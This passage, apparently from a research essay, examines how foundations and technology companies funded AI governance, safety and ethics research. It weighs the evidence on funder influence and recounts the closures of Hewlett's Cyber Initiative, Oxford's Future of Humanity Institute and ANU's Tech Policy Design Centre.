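The well-known figure of 58 percent is the share of professors in the bottom row, 19 of the 33 whose funding was known. It leaves out another 16 professors whose funding was unknown. If none of those 16 had company money, the share among all 49 would be 39 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 71 percent. These figures assume that the published CVs are complete, which they may not be.

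In the middle row, professors who worked on AI in general were just as likely to have had company money as those who had written about ethics. So the figure is poor evidence that companies were singling out ethicists. It fits the simpler explanation that companies funded a great many AI professors, some of whom also wrote about ethics. The gap in the last column is larger, but with only 33 people it amounts to about three professors.

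Abdalla and Abdalla describe the 58 percent as "looking to Big Tech for money", and say this lets companies influence what those professors work on. The data do not establish this, because a single award ten years earlier counts the same as a large current grant, and they did not examine whether funded professors wrote different papers from unfunded ones. They are more careful elsewhere, where they do not claim that companies set out to manipulate academics, expect most of the influence to be unconscious, and warn against generalising from four elite universities. Mohamed Abdalla also disclosed a past internship at Google, which would count as a tie under the wider measure.

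A smaller count in the same paper covered commentaries in *Nature* and *Science*. Ten of the 17 on the social effects of AI, or 59 percent, had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to a company. This count seems to be the source of a figure in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), which cites 59 percent for papers on ethics in "top AI journals". That sounds like a much bigger sample than 17 commentaries in two general science magazines.

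### Counts since 2024

In a far larger count, Gnewuch and Ruas checked which funders were acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. For 2018 to 2022, about 10 percent of papers acknowledged a company, 51 percent acknowledged a nonprofit or public body, and the remaining 39 percent named no funder. Twelve percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with nonprofit or public funding.

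This separates companies from other funders, but it puts the Hewlett Foundation in the same group as the US National Science Foundation. Governments fund a lot of computer science, so they probably account for most of the 51 percent. The conferences also cover AI research in general, very little of which is about governance. The list of funders is public, so someone could pick out the foundations by hand.

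Sorting papers by type of funder would be difficult, because one paper can have several types. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges support from OpenAI, Google, the National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy. One author had money from Google, the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation. Assigning the paper to a single category would be arbitrary. The funders are also hard to classify. Abdalla and Abdalla count OpenAI as a big technology company, although it had received a grant from Open Philanthropy.

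Other counts sort papers by their authors' employers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities and found that the companies' work on safety and reliability was cited far more, and that the two groups concentrated on different subjects. A university author may have company money, foundation money or neither, so this comparison can't show how foundation funding affects research.

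The most careful recent count comes from a neighbouring field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for any author who had recently worked for, written with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such a tie in 49 percent of the articles, but the article itself revealed one in only 20 percent of cases.

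*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) mentions researchers who named a company as their funder and still declared no competing interests. It suggests, as a guess, that researchers see their ties as irrelevant to their choices. If so, they may not have been hiding anything. The same could easily be true of people with foundation grants, who may not think of a charity as having interests at all.

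Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found a pattern that looks like selection. Only 21 percent of authors had any tie to the companies, and the top tenth accounted for 79 percent of the years of company support. Articles with ties were more common than expected in research on why people share false news, and rarer in research on how the platforms themselves work. Research that blames users suits a platform better than research that blames its design. But experiments on sharing may also attract company money for ordinary reasons, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the companies redirected anyone's research.

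For journal editors, the study's team could compare public funding records with the editors' own CVs. The public records contained only 14 percent of the years in which an editor had received company money. If foundation grants are as badly recorded, a count based on acknowledgements could miss most of the money. Foundations' tax returns would help, although they usually name the university and not the professor.

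### Studies of the AI safety and AI ethics communities

Foundations paid for much of the early work on AI safety, which deals largely with risks from advanced systems, and on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination. Several studies have examined these two communities, but none was designed to measure the effect of a grant.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed and colleagues study how the AI safety community keeps itself going by examining four places where it forms its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how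 to do the most good.

The study describes how a computer science student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, join a forum, follow its career advice and take a job at an AI company, while still reading the community's papers. Donors can pay for nearly every stage. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of the FTX Future Fund, which strengthened many of these organisations in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. If they are right, people who find the ideas convincing are selected at every stage, not only when a funder chooses a grantee. By the time someone applies for a grant, the funder may have little left to influence.

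This is a plausible account of how a field can come to agree with its donors. However, most academic fields also have their own student groups, prizes and career paths. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, and a similar study of AI ethics might have found much the same thing.

The claim that the community is coherent also needs some qualification. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with people in the field from March 2023 to February 2024, found them more divided than outsiders may assume. The interviewer asked what they expected to happen, what research would help most and what mistakes the community had made. One interviewee led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical research. People can share a funder and a general worry and still disagree about what to do, though insiders also notice small disagreements more than outsiders do.

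The researchers who study these communities have funders and allegiances too. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), two people from Data & Society introduced the special issue in which Ahmed and colleagues published. Data & Society also depends on foundations, and it belongs to the side of the debate that stresses present harms. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), which studied the fairness conference and surveyed its community, acknowledges MacArthur Foundation money for one of its authors. It would be odd to apply the selection effect only to AI safety, though these ties don't make the findings wrong.

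Network studies can cover more people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find papers on safety or ethics, then looked at who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within the same field, safety or ethics, and that 5 percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of the links between the two.

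The overall figure is higher than the figure for either camp alone, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, probably because of how the study treated authors whose papers used keywords from both sides. Although these authors made up 51 percent of the sample, the division still seems to be real. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the overall figure rose to 89.7 percent, which suggests that a fairly small number of people connect the two sides.

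Roytburg and Miller's network analysis uses keywords and co-authorship, not grants, so it does not show where donors' money went. Donors had at least two ideas of the problem from the start, and their funding may have shaped the network, but people also tend to write with colleagues who share their training and subject, whoever funds them. Adding each author's funders to the network would show whether two people with the same donor are more likely to work together than two people with the same topic.

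*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with anticipating what future systems might do. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Part of the contrast may come from how the papers were collected, because the ethics papers came from two conferences and most of the safety papers came from the websites of chosen organisations and individuals. Those organisations included Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as nonprofits such as RAND, so the safety group mixes company and foundation money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that studying the communities themselves would need separate sociological research.

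### Experiments on sponsorship and trust

The strongest evidence that research findings vary with the funder comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with other studies. The manufacturers' studies were about a third more likely to have favourable conclusions. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, and companies may choose to test the drugs most likely to work, which would be a fairly harmless selection effect.

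Experiments on how funding affects readers are easier to run than experiments on how it affects research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American doctors summaries of trials of imaginary drugs. They varied the quality of the trial and the stated funder, and 269 doctors replied. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a company as when it was the government's National Institutes of Health. Disclosure made the doctors more sceptical of company-funded trials even when the methods were good.

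These results apply only loosely to think tanks. A drug company has a product to sell, while a foundation usually has a view of the world. Other researchers can try to repeat a drug trial's measurable result, but no later trial will confirm or refute the recommendations in a think tank report. The medical evidence makes it reasonable to expect that funders matter, but we can't infer from it how much a foundation shifts a policy report, or whether readers would treat a foundation more like the government or more like a company.

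An experiment could settle the second point fairly cheaply. A researcher could give congressional staff the same memo on AI licensing and vary only the funder named at the bottom, listing a foundation, an AI company, a government agency or no funder. The effect of funding on the think tanks is harder to test, since few donors would award grants by lottery. A sudden change of donors might serve as a natural experiment. CSET's funders had changed greatly by 2025, so a researcher could compare its topics before and after, but it also got a new leader that year, and the effects of the two changes would be hard to separate.

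Polls suggest that the American public is already suspicious. The Quincy Institute cites a 2022 survey in which 48 percent of respondents considered think tank staff and policy experts valuable to society, compared with 82 percent for doctors and 60 percent for lawyers. The most common reason for distrust was suspicion of a hidden agenda, followed by a lack of openness about who was paying. The brief concludes that transparency is the best way to restore trust. But the experiment with doctors suggests that readers who learn who paid for the work may trust it less, which could still be an improvement if they had been trusting it too much.

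### Ratings of think tank disclosure

Transparify, a nonprofit based in Georgia in the Caucasus, began rating think tanks' openness about money in the 2010s. Its top score of five stars went to organisations that disclosed their donors, the amount each gave and the purpose of each donation, according to LSE (2017). A think tank that kept all its donors secret got zero, and one that seemed open but hid major donors was rated "deceptive", an even lower category. The last ratings, in 2018, covered 92 think tanks in 24 countries, according to Tax Justice Network's *Who funds you* (2018).

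The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes what it sees as a militarised American foreign policy, has since produced its own ratings. Its 2025 brief scored 50 leading American think tanks. Each could earn a star for publishing a list of donors, for having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, and for updating the list every year. It got two more stars for giving exact amounts, or one for sorting donors into at least four bands. Nine think tanks were fully transparent, 23 partly so, and 18 disclosed almost nothing. (The institute gave itself four stars, and acknowledged that it employed the brief's authors.)

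The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) extended the tracker to 75 foreign policy think tanks and found that about 40 percent named no donors. The earlier brief had found 36 percent, but the list had since grown by half, so the increase doesn't show that think tanks became more secretive. The press release suggested that money from arms makers and foreign governments might explain why so many think tanks backed the war. The earlier brief was more careful and said that the data did not imply causation and that donors may seek out institutions that already agree with them.

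On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports a survey in which only 35 percent of North American respondents disclosed their funding sources, compared with 58 percent in Africa and 67 percent in Asia. The article's author also co-wrote the Quincy brief, so the two sources are not fully independent. Think tanks that answer surveys may be more open than those that don't, in which case the true figures would be lower in every region.

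These ratings measure openness, which is different from independence. The Berggruen Institute is in Quincy's most transparent group although all its money comes from one donor. CSET would probably earn three or four stars under the same rules, because it publishes a yearly list of donors in several bands. It would have earned about the same when Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all its money. CSET later changed its top band in a way that hid how much more Open Philanthropy gave than other donors, but that change would not have lowered its rating.

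The ratings also cover foundations less thoroughly than other donors. Quincy's tracker covers money from governments and military contractors, partly because tracking every donor would have been too much work. Its proposed disclosure law would apply to companies and governments but not foundations. The Brookings Institution refuses anonymity to companies and governments but considers it case by case for foundations and individuals. Readers can sometimes find such a grant in an American foundation's tax return, but only if they know which foundation to look up.

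## How the programmes ended and what remained

By 2026 several of the early programmes had closed, for different reasons. Hewlett ended its cybersecurity programme on the date it had set. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had spent its money by 2022, and Minderoo dropped technology from its strategy in 2023. Oxford and the Australian National University each closed a centre, though much of the Oxford centre's biggest grant was still unspent.

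| Ending | Example | Who decided | Warning | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned exit | Hewlett's Cyber Initiative, 2014–2023 | The funder | Several years | University programmes, and at least one think tank with other donors |
| Fund spent out | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017–2022 | The donors, who pledged a fixed sum | Implied from the start | The fairness conference and some grantees' own work |
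| Change of strategy | Minderoo's Frontier Technology, 2019–2023 | The foundation's leaders | None in public | Centres at Cambridge and Western Australia |
| Closure by the host | Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024 | Oxford University | A hiring freeze from 2020 | An independent AI governance centre and scattered staff |
| Closure by the host | Tech Policy Design Centre, 2021–2024 | Australian National University | Apparently a few weeks | An independent institute |

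### Hewlett's planned exit

The Hewlett Foundation intended from the start to stop funding cybersecurity policy once the field could support itself. In March 2014, *A Proposed Cyber Initiative* (Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer, 2014) outlined for the foundation's board what governments and companies were already doing and where a foundation might help. The foundation then announced $20 million over five years.

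Hewlett's cyber policy programme gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and was renewed in 2017. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* put the new commitment at $50 million over five more years. By the end of 2023 the programme had awarded $163.6 million, about seven times as much as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Only part of this paid for work on AI, because Hewlett also counted encryption, surveillance, privacy and the running of the internet as "cyber policy".

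Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) divides the total into $157 million for 344 grants and $6.6 million for 74 contracts. The average grant was about $456,000, but seven universities and colleges received between 41 and 44 percent of the grant money. The three original anchors received 29 percent, and four colleges that joined near the end received $5 million to $6 million each. The other 337 grants averaged roughly $270,000.

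The four late grants went to minority-serving institutions, American colleges where many or most students come from minority groups. In 2020 Hewlett had hired two consultants, Jodi Nelson and Claire McGuinnes, to evaluate its university grants. According to the foundation, they found no minority-serving institutions among the grantees and recommended funding some. Hewlett made the grants in 2022 and 2023 to Florida A&M University, Florida International University, Spelman College and Turtle Mountain Community College.

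By then the foundation was about to leave. Earlier grantees had received years of meetings, introductions and advice as well as money, and some of Informing Change's interviewees wished the four colleges had joined early enough to benefit in the same way. A large grant made just before an exit can also send a confusing signal. *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) reports this warning from a leader of the Annie E. Casey Foundation, who said that foundations often scale up their efforts in the last few years while winding down their involvement.

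Cao Yu and colleagues interviewed 30 leaders from 17 foundations for The California Endowment, which was preparing its own exit. They recommend planning the end when designing the programme, and telling grantees honestly which decisions are still open. A representative of the Mott Foundation said that a funder may answer "yes", "no" or "we don't know" but should never say "maybe", which creates false hope. The advice is sensible, but it comes almost entirely from funders, only a handful of whom had been through a complete exit. Most of the programmes they described were also local community projects, which differ a good deal from research centres.

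Hewlett followed much of this advice. It published an end date, hired consultants to strengthen grantees as organisations, and helped grantees prepare to raise money elsewhere. Informing Change suggested that more grantees might have used the consultants and got more out of them if Hewlett had explained more concretely what each could offer.

### What the 2023 evaluation found

Informing Change began work in summer 2022 and reported in October 2023. The evaluators read internal memos, earlier evaluations and outside studies of the field, and used survey data that Camber Collective had collected. They also interviewed foundation staff, a sample of grantees, consultants who had supported the programme, and other funders.

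Most of the evaluators' interviewees had worked with Hewlett or taken its money, so their praise is weaker evidence than their doubts. The list of interviewees included no officials, although informing officials was one of the programme's main purposes. The interviewees had mixed views on whether policymakers understood the subject any better.

The university programmes looked likely to continue. Enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at the universities with grants, other universities had started programmes, and many interviewees were confident that the centres would last. Universities, unlike think tanks, can also pay for courses partly from students' fees. But employers' demand for cyber policy graduates was still low. Nelson and McGuinnes had found other obstacles in 2020, including promotion committees that gave scholars little credit for working across disciplines and difficulty in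 getting support from university leaders.

Think tanks had a less certain future. After 2017 Hewlett had concentrated on fewer of them, with larger, longer and more flexible grants. Its "anchor think tanks" included CSET, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the R Street Institute and the CyberPeace Institute. Informing Change could not tell whether the think tanks and other nonprofits had enough money to last without Hewlett.

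The Hewlett Foundation was more optimistic. Its *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* predicted that what the foundation had helped to build would "persist and thrive". It also called the programme "indispensable" to the field, while admitting that this was not easy to prove. It concluded that the foundation's grants had both created the wave of interest in cyber policy and ridden it. That is probably right, since large hacks and foreign interference in elections would have drawn attention to the subject anyway.

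Hewlett had also hoped to attract other funders. Some interviewees thought more foundations would have joined if Hewlett had approached them early as partners, and guessed that its large first grants had made further money look unnecessary. Only foundations that considered the subject and stayed out could confirm this, and some may have stayed out because they found it too technical. Informing Change also thought it had made sense for Hewlett to go first, because few foundations will risk money on results that are uncertain and hard to measure. Hewlett could have done both, by going first and then looking for partners in 2017, when it renewed the programme.

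The evaluators finished before Hewlett closed the Cyber Initiative, so they could only predict what would survive. CSET survived with a different group of donors, and Hewlett gave it another grant ten months after the initiative closed.

It is harder to say what happened to the others. The Carnegie Endowment is more than a century old, so its survival is little evidence of how its cyber policy work fared. *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*, from the Hewlett-funded UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, lists an AI Policy Hub and an AI Security Initiative among the centre's programmes. Moving into AI may have made it easier to find new donors. Finding out how many of Hewlett's grantees still work on cyber policy would be possible, but it would mean looking up every recipient.

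### Why money did not save the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. It was planned to last three years, funded by the IT entrepreneur James Martin, but it lasted 19 and became one of the first places where anyone worked full-time on AI safety and governance.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives most of the sums in this table. Anders Sandberg worked at the institute for most of its existence and describes his account as neither unbiased nor complete.

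| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million, then £1.2 million | 2006–2012 and 2012–2014 |
| Amlin, an insurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2 million | After 2014 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million, then £13.3 million | 2017 and 2018 |

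Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* also reports £1 million from Elon Musk in 2015. This may be part of the $1.8 million in the table, because Musk paid for much of the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants.

In its early years the institute had to take on less relevant projects to pay its bills. Open Philanthropy's money came with few restrictions, so the institute no longer needed to do this. The 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in the first decade, and at the time it was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute grew to about 40 people. But the faculty had few administrators to handle hiring, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. As a result, much of the grant went unspent.

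Staff thought the faculty's bureaucracy was stifling their work. By their count, one small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, a donor offered to fund an expansion of the institute's Covid-19 forecasts, but the university's rules made the money too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

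The faculty had complaints too. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* lists among them staff who used Gmail instead of university email, staff who travelled without risk assessments, and a forgotten SIM card whose monthly charges the faculty had to pay. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once helped to run the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics and sometimes misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take their messages.

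The institute probably closed mainly because it had outgrown its host, not because of a SIM card. It had become larger than the faculty, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The institute's staff valued ideas that might change what governments or AI researchers did, whereas philosophers valued papers in leading journals.

The institute asked its biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff told Ough that this was badly received. One reason foundations give for choosing universities is their independence from outside control. That independence also lets a university ignore a donor's wishes about how to run a centre, and in this case it left the donor unable to protect the people it had funded.

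Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter, which criticised Bostrom's management, reached the faculty. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996 and apologised for it, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

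Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and denied that the email had played a part. In public, Oxford has said little except that the closure was a "difficult decision" and that it thanked the researchers. Chris Timpson, who chaired the faculty from 2018, declined to comment, so most of what is known about the faculty's view comes from people who disagreed with it. Ough notes that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional centre, survived in the same faculty until November 2024, so the conduct of Bostrom's institute may have mattered as much as its subject. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Bostrom's institute, called the closure "overdetermined" in a eulogy at the pub.

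Short contracts made the institute easy to close, because the faculty could let them run out. The institute usually hired people for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30 percent of them. He defends this practice as a way to take chances on unusual candidates, since a university can hardly dismiss anyone.

The institute's leaders considered appointing a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. None of these plans worked, and many staff did not want to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

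The Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe started at the institute in 2017 and which became its largest group, had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules. As the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, it took in its largest group of year-long visitors in 2025, by its own account, and former participants in its programmes went that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Its success shows that work begun at Oxford could continue elsewhere, although by then it was also much easier to raise money for AI governance than it had been in 2017.

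Others found new positions one by one. By late 2024 Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, so some of the work stayed at the university. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded an AI safety company, and Sandberg had joined a new centre for research on the long-term future. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, on a site that former staff set up outside Oxford, points out that AI companies, government agencies and academic centres now study its topics. These organisations do not replace a single place where the institute's staff talked to each other every day.

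### Australia's "permanent" centre

The Australian National University closed its Tech Policy Design Centre for lack of money rather than over a dispute. Johanna Weaver, a former diplomat who had negotiated for Australia on cybersecurity at the United Nations, founded the centre in 2021. It advised governments and companies on how to design technology regulation. On 7 February 2024 the university announced that the centre, which had begun as a pilot, was now permanent (ANU 2024). It also announced a new course and an independent advisory board, which met for the first time that day.

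The centre's permanent status lasted less than a year. In October the university, which faced a deficit of A$250 million, said it might cut up to 600 jobs. Capital Brief's *ANU axes tech policy centre as financial troubles bite* then reported that staff had been told the centre, which had about a dozen employees, would close at the end of the month. Brookes, in *Funding cuts rip through ANU innovation initiatives*, links the closure to A$55 million in cuts to innovation funding. The university had long supported new projects with discretionary money, which is among the easiest funding to withdraw.

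Weaver called the closure the "end of a chapter". In January 2025 she, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Sunita Kumar opened the independent Tech Policy Design Institute in Canberra. The institute's backers included two government departments, a professional association, and the companies Atlassian, Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe, Amazon and Apple, according to Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025).

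Weaver argued that taking money from government, industry and charities would stop any one group from capturing the institute. Mixed funding protects it against the loss of a single donor, which the centre had just suffered. Whether it also protects the institute's choice of questions is less clear, because six technology companies may compete in the market and still want similar things from a regulator. Atlassian's global policy chief also sat on the institute's board, but its advisers included Australia's online safety regulator and Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal research.

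The institute was still active in mid-2026. That June, Spatial Source's *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026) covered the institute's assessment of Australia's strengths and weaknesses in AI.

### What outsiders can still see

Hewlett left the best public record. Its web page *The Cyber Initiative* introduces a set of projects that the foundation commissioned as it left the field. They include the final evaluation, a short history of the field by Garrett Graff, a study of media coverage of cyber issues, a comparison of university courses, and a video of interviews. The 2014 board memo also survives in Stanford's web archive, so readers can compare what the foundation's staff expected with what happened. Hewlett paid for all the closing projects, however, and two of them came from its own grantees. Some internal documents that the evaluators cite remain unpublished.

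The Future of Humanity Institute's records survived mainly because its staff prepared for the closure. They lost the ability to update its website in 2022, two years before the institute closed, and a short statement replaced the site on the day of the closure. Former staff have since collected reports, a list of publications and links to old copies of the site at the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores web pages. Sandberg cites one of those copies for the announcement of the £13.3 million grant.

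Oxford's archive also holds the institute's final report. The catalogue entry (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024) gives the deposit date as 12 April 2024, four days before the institute closed.

Old web pages can make closed centres look open. A stored copy of the Future of Humanity Institute's former home page still describes it in the present tense, with Bostrom as director, and includes a sign-up for announcements. ANU's announcement that its centre was permanent is also still online. Minderoo, by contrast, removed its technology programme from its website.

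Closures are easy to miss. University press offices announce new centres but seldom announce when one has ended. Grant databases list what a foundation paid, so a refusal to renew appears only as the absence of a later grant. University centres do not file their own tax returns, so a closure cannot be detected from filings that stop. Specialist business outlets, which keep much of their reporting for subscribers, provided most of the news coverage of the ANU closure.

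The lab that Minderoo funded in Western Australia is now the UWA Tech & Policy Lab, which describes itself as the successor to the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab. It received gifts from Minderoo in 2020 and 2021 and now has money from government, industry and the university, including competitive research grants. Someone searching for the old name could wrongly conclude that the lab had closed.

The available evidence is biased towards success, because groups that closed usually have nobody left to maintain their websites, write annual reports or answer evaluators' emails. A history based on what is online in 2026 will therefore tend to overestimate how many of the early institutions lasted.

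### Which terms helped work to survive

Hewlett's $15 million grants to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley were one-time payments, so the universities had no reason to expect renewal. They had years to build courses and attract students before the money ran out. Their experience is probably the strongest argument for a planned exit, though all three are rich and could have kept small programmes going under almost any terms.

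The Oxford case suggests that long-term grants with few restrictions on topic are more valuable than large ones. Sandberg reaches this conclusion, and the unspent Open Philanthropy grant supports it. Hewlett's grantees made a similar point about flexible funding. One said such funding had made it possible to hire people and let them learn how policy works without immediately having to raise money for their jobs.

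A flexible grant is of little use if the host university will not let anyone spend it. A funder could use the grant agreement to require the university to fill agreed posts within a set time, or to let unspent money follow the team to a new host. Universities would not like the second condition. A team with some legal and financial independence has less need for that condition, as the Governance of AI team showed by leaving three years before its parent closed.

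Permanent posts also offer protection, but they are expensive, and a foundation can rarely make a university create them. The staff in Canberra learned that announcing a centre as permanent does not give the same protection. A university that means to keep a centre can give it a regular budget instead of discretionary money.

Depending on one funder was dangerous even when the funder was rich and friendly. CSET had time to find other donors because its largest grant ran for several years. The ANU centre had a few weeks, but its founders started again within months, perhaps because governments and companies already used their advice. A group of philosophers given the same notice might have found it much harder.

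These cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to rank the terms. The centres given long notice were mostly at wealthy universities, and the groups that found new funders quickly worked on subjects that had become fashionable.

### Who has paid since 2025

The institutions that survived have drawn their new funding from a wider mix of sources, with a larger share from companies. Google.org has become a leading donor to CSET, and the institute in Canberra and the lab in Western Australia both take money from industry. Some early funders had chosen these subjects because they did not want companies to pay for the research.

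Google.org also pays for smaller pieces of policy work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), written for a research centre in Montreal, examines how to make different countries' AI rules and standards fit together. Google.org's grant covered the report, three webinars, three opinion pieces and a workshop. The report discloses the grant and declares no conflict of interest. Google has an interest in the subject, because a company that sells AI in many countries saves money if their rules match. That does not make the recommendations wrong, and many small firms would also benefit from matching rules.

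Foundations remain in the field. Humanity AI's $500 million pledge is far larger than any of the early programmes, and the Packard Foundation has also taken an interest. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) surveyed work on how AI affects democracy. It disclosed that two of its three authors worked for Packard and that some of the organisations it discussed were Packard grantees.

The new foundation money does not necessarily go to the same kinds of groups. A university centre like those of 2017 would often not qualify for Humanity AI's open call, which favours community-led work. Such a centre may now have to change its work or ask a company for money. It is not yet known whether foundations give such centres more or less in total than they did before 2025, because the grant data for 2025 are incomplete.
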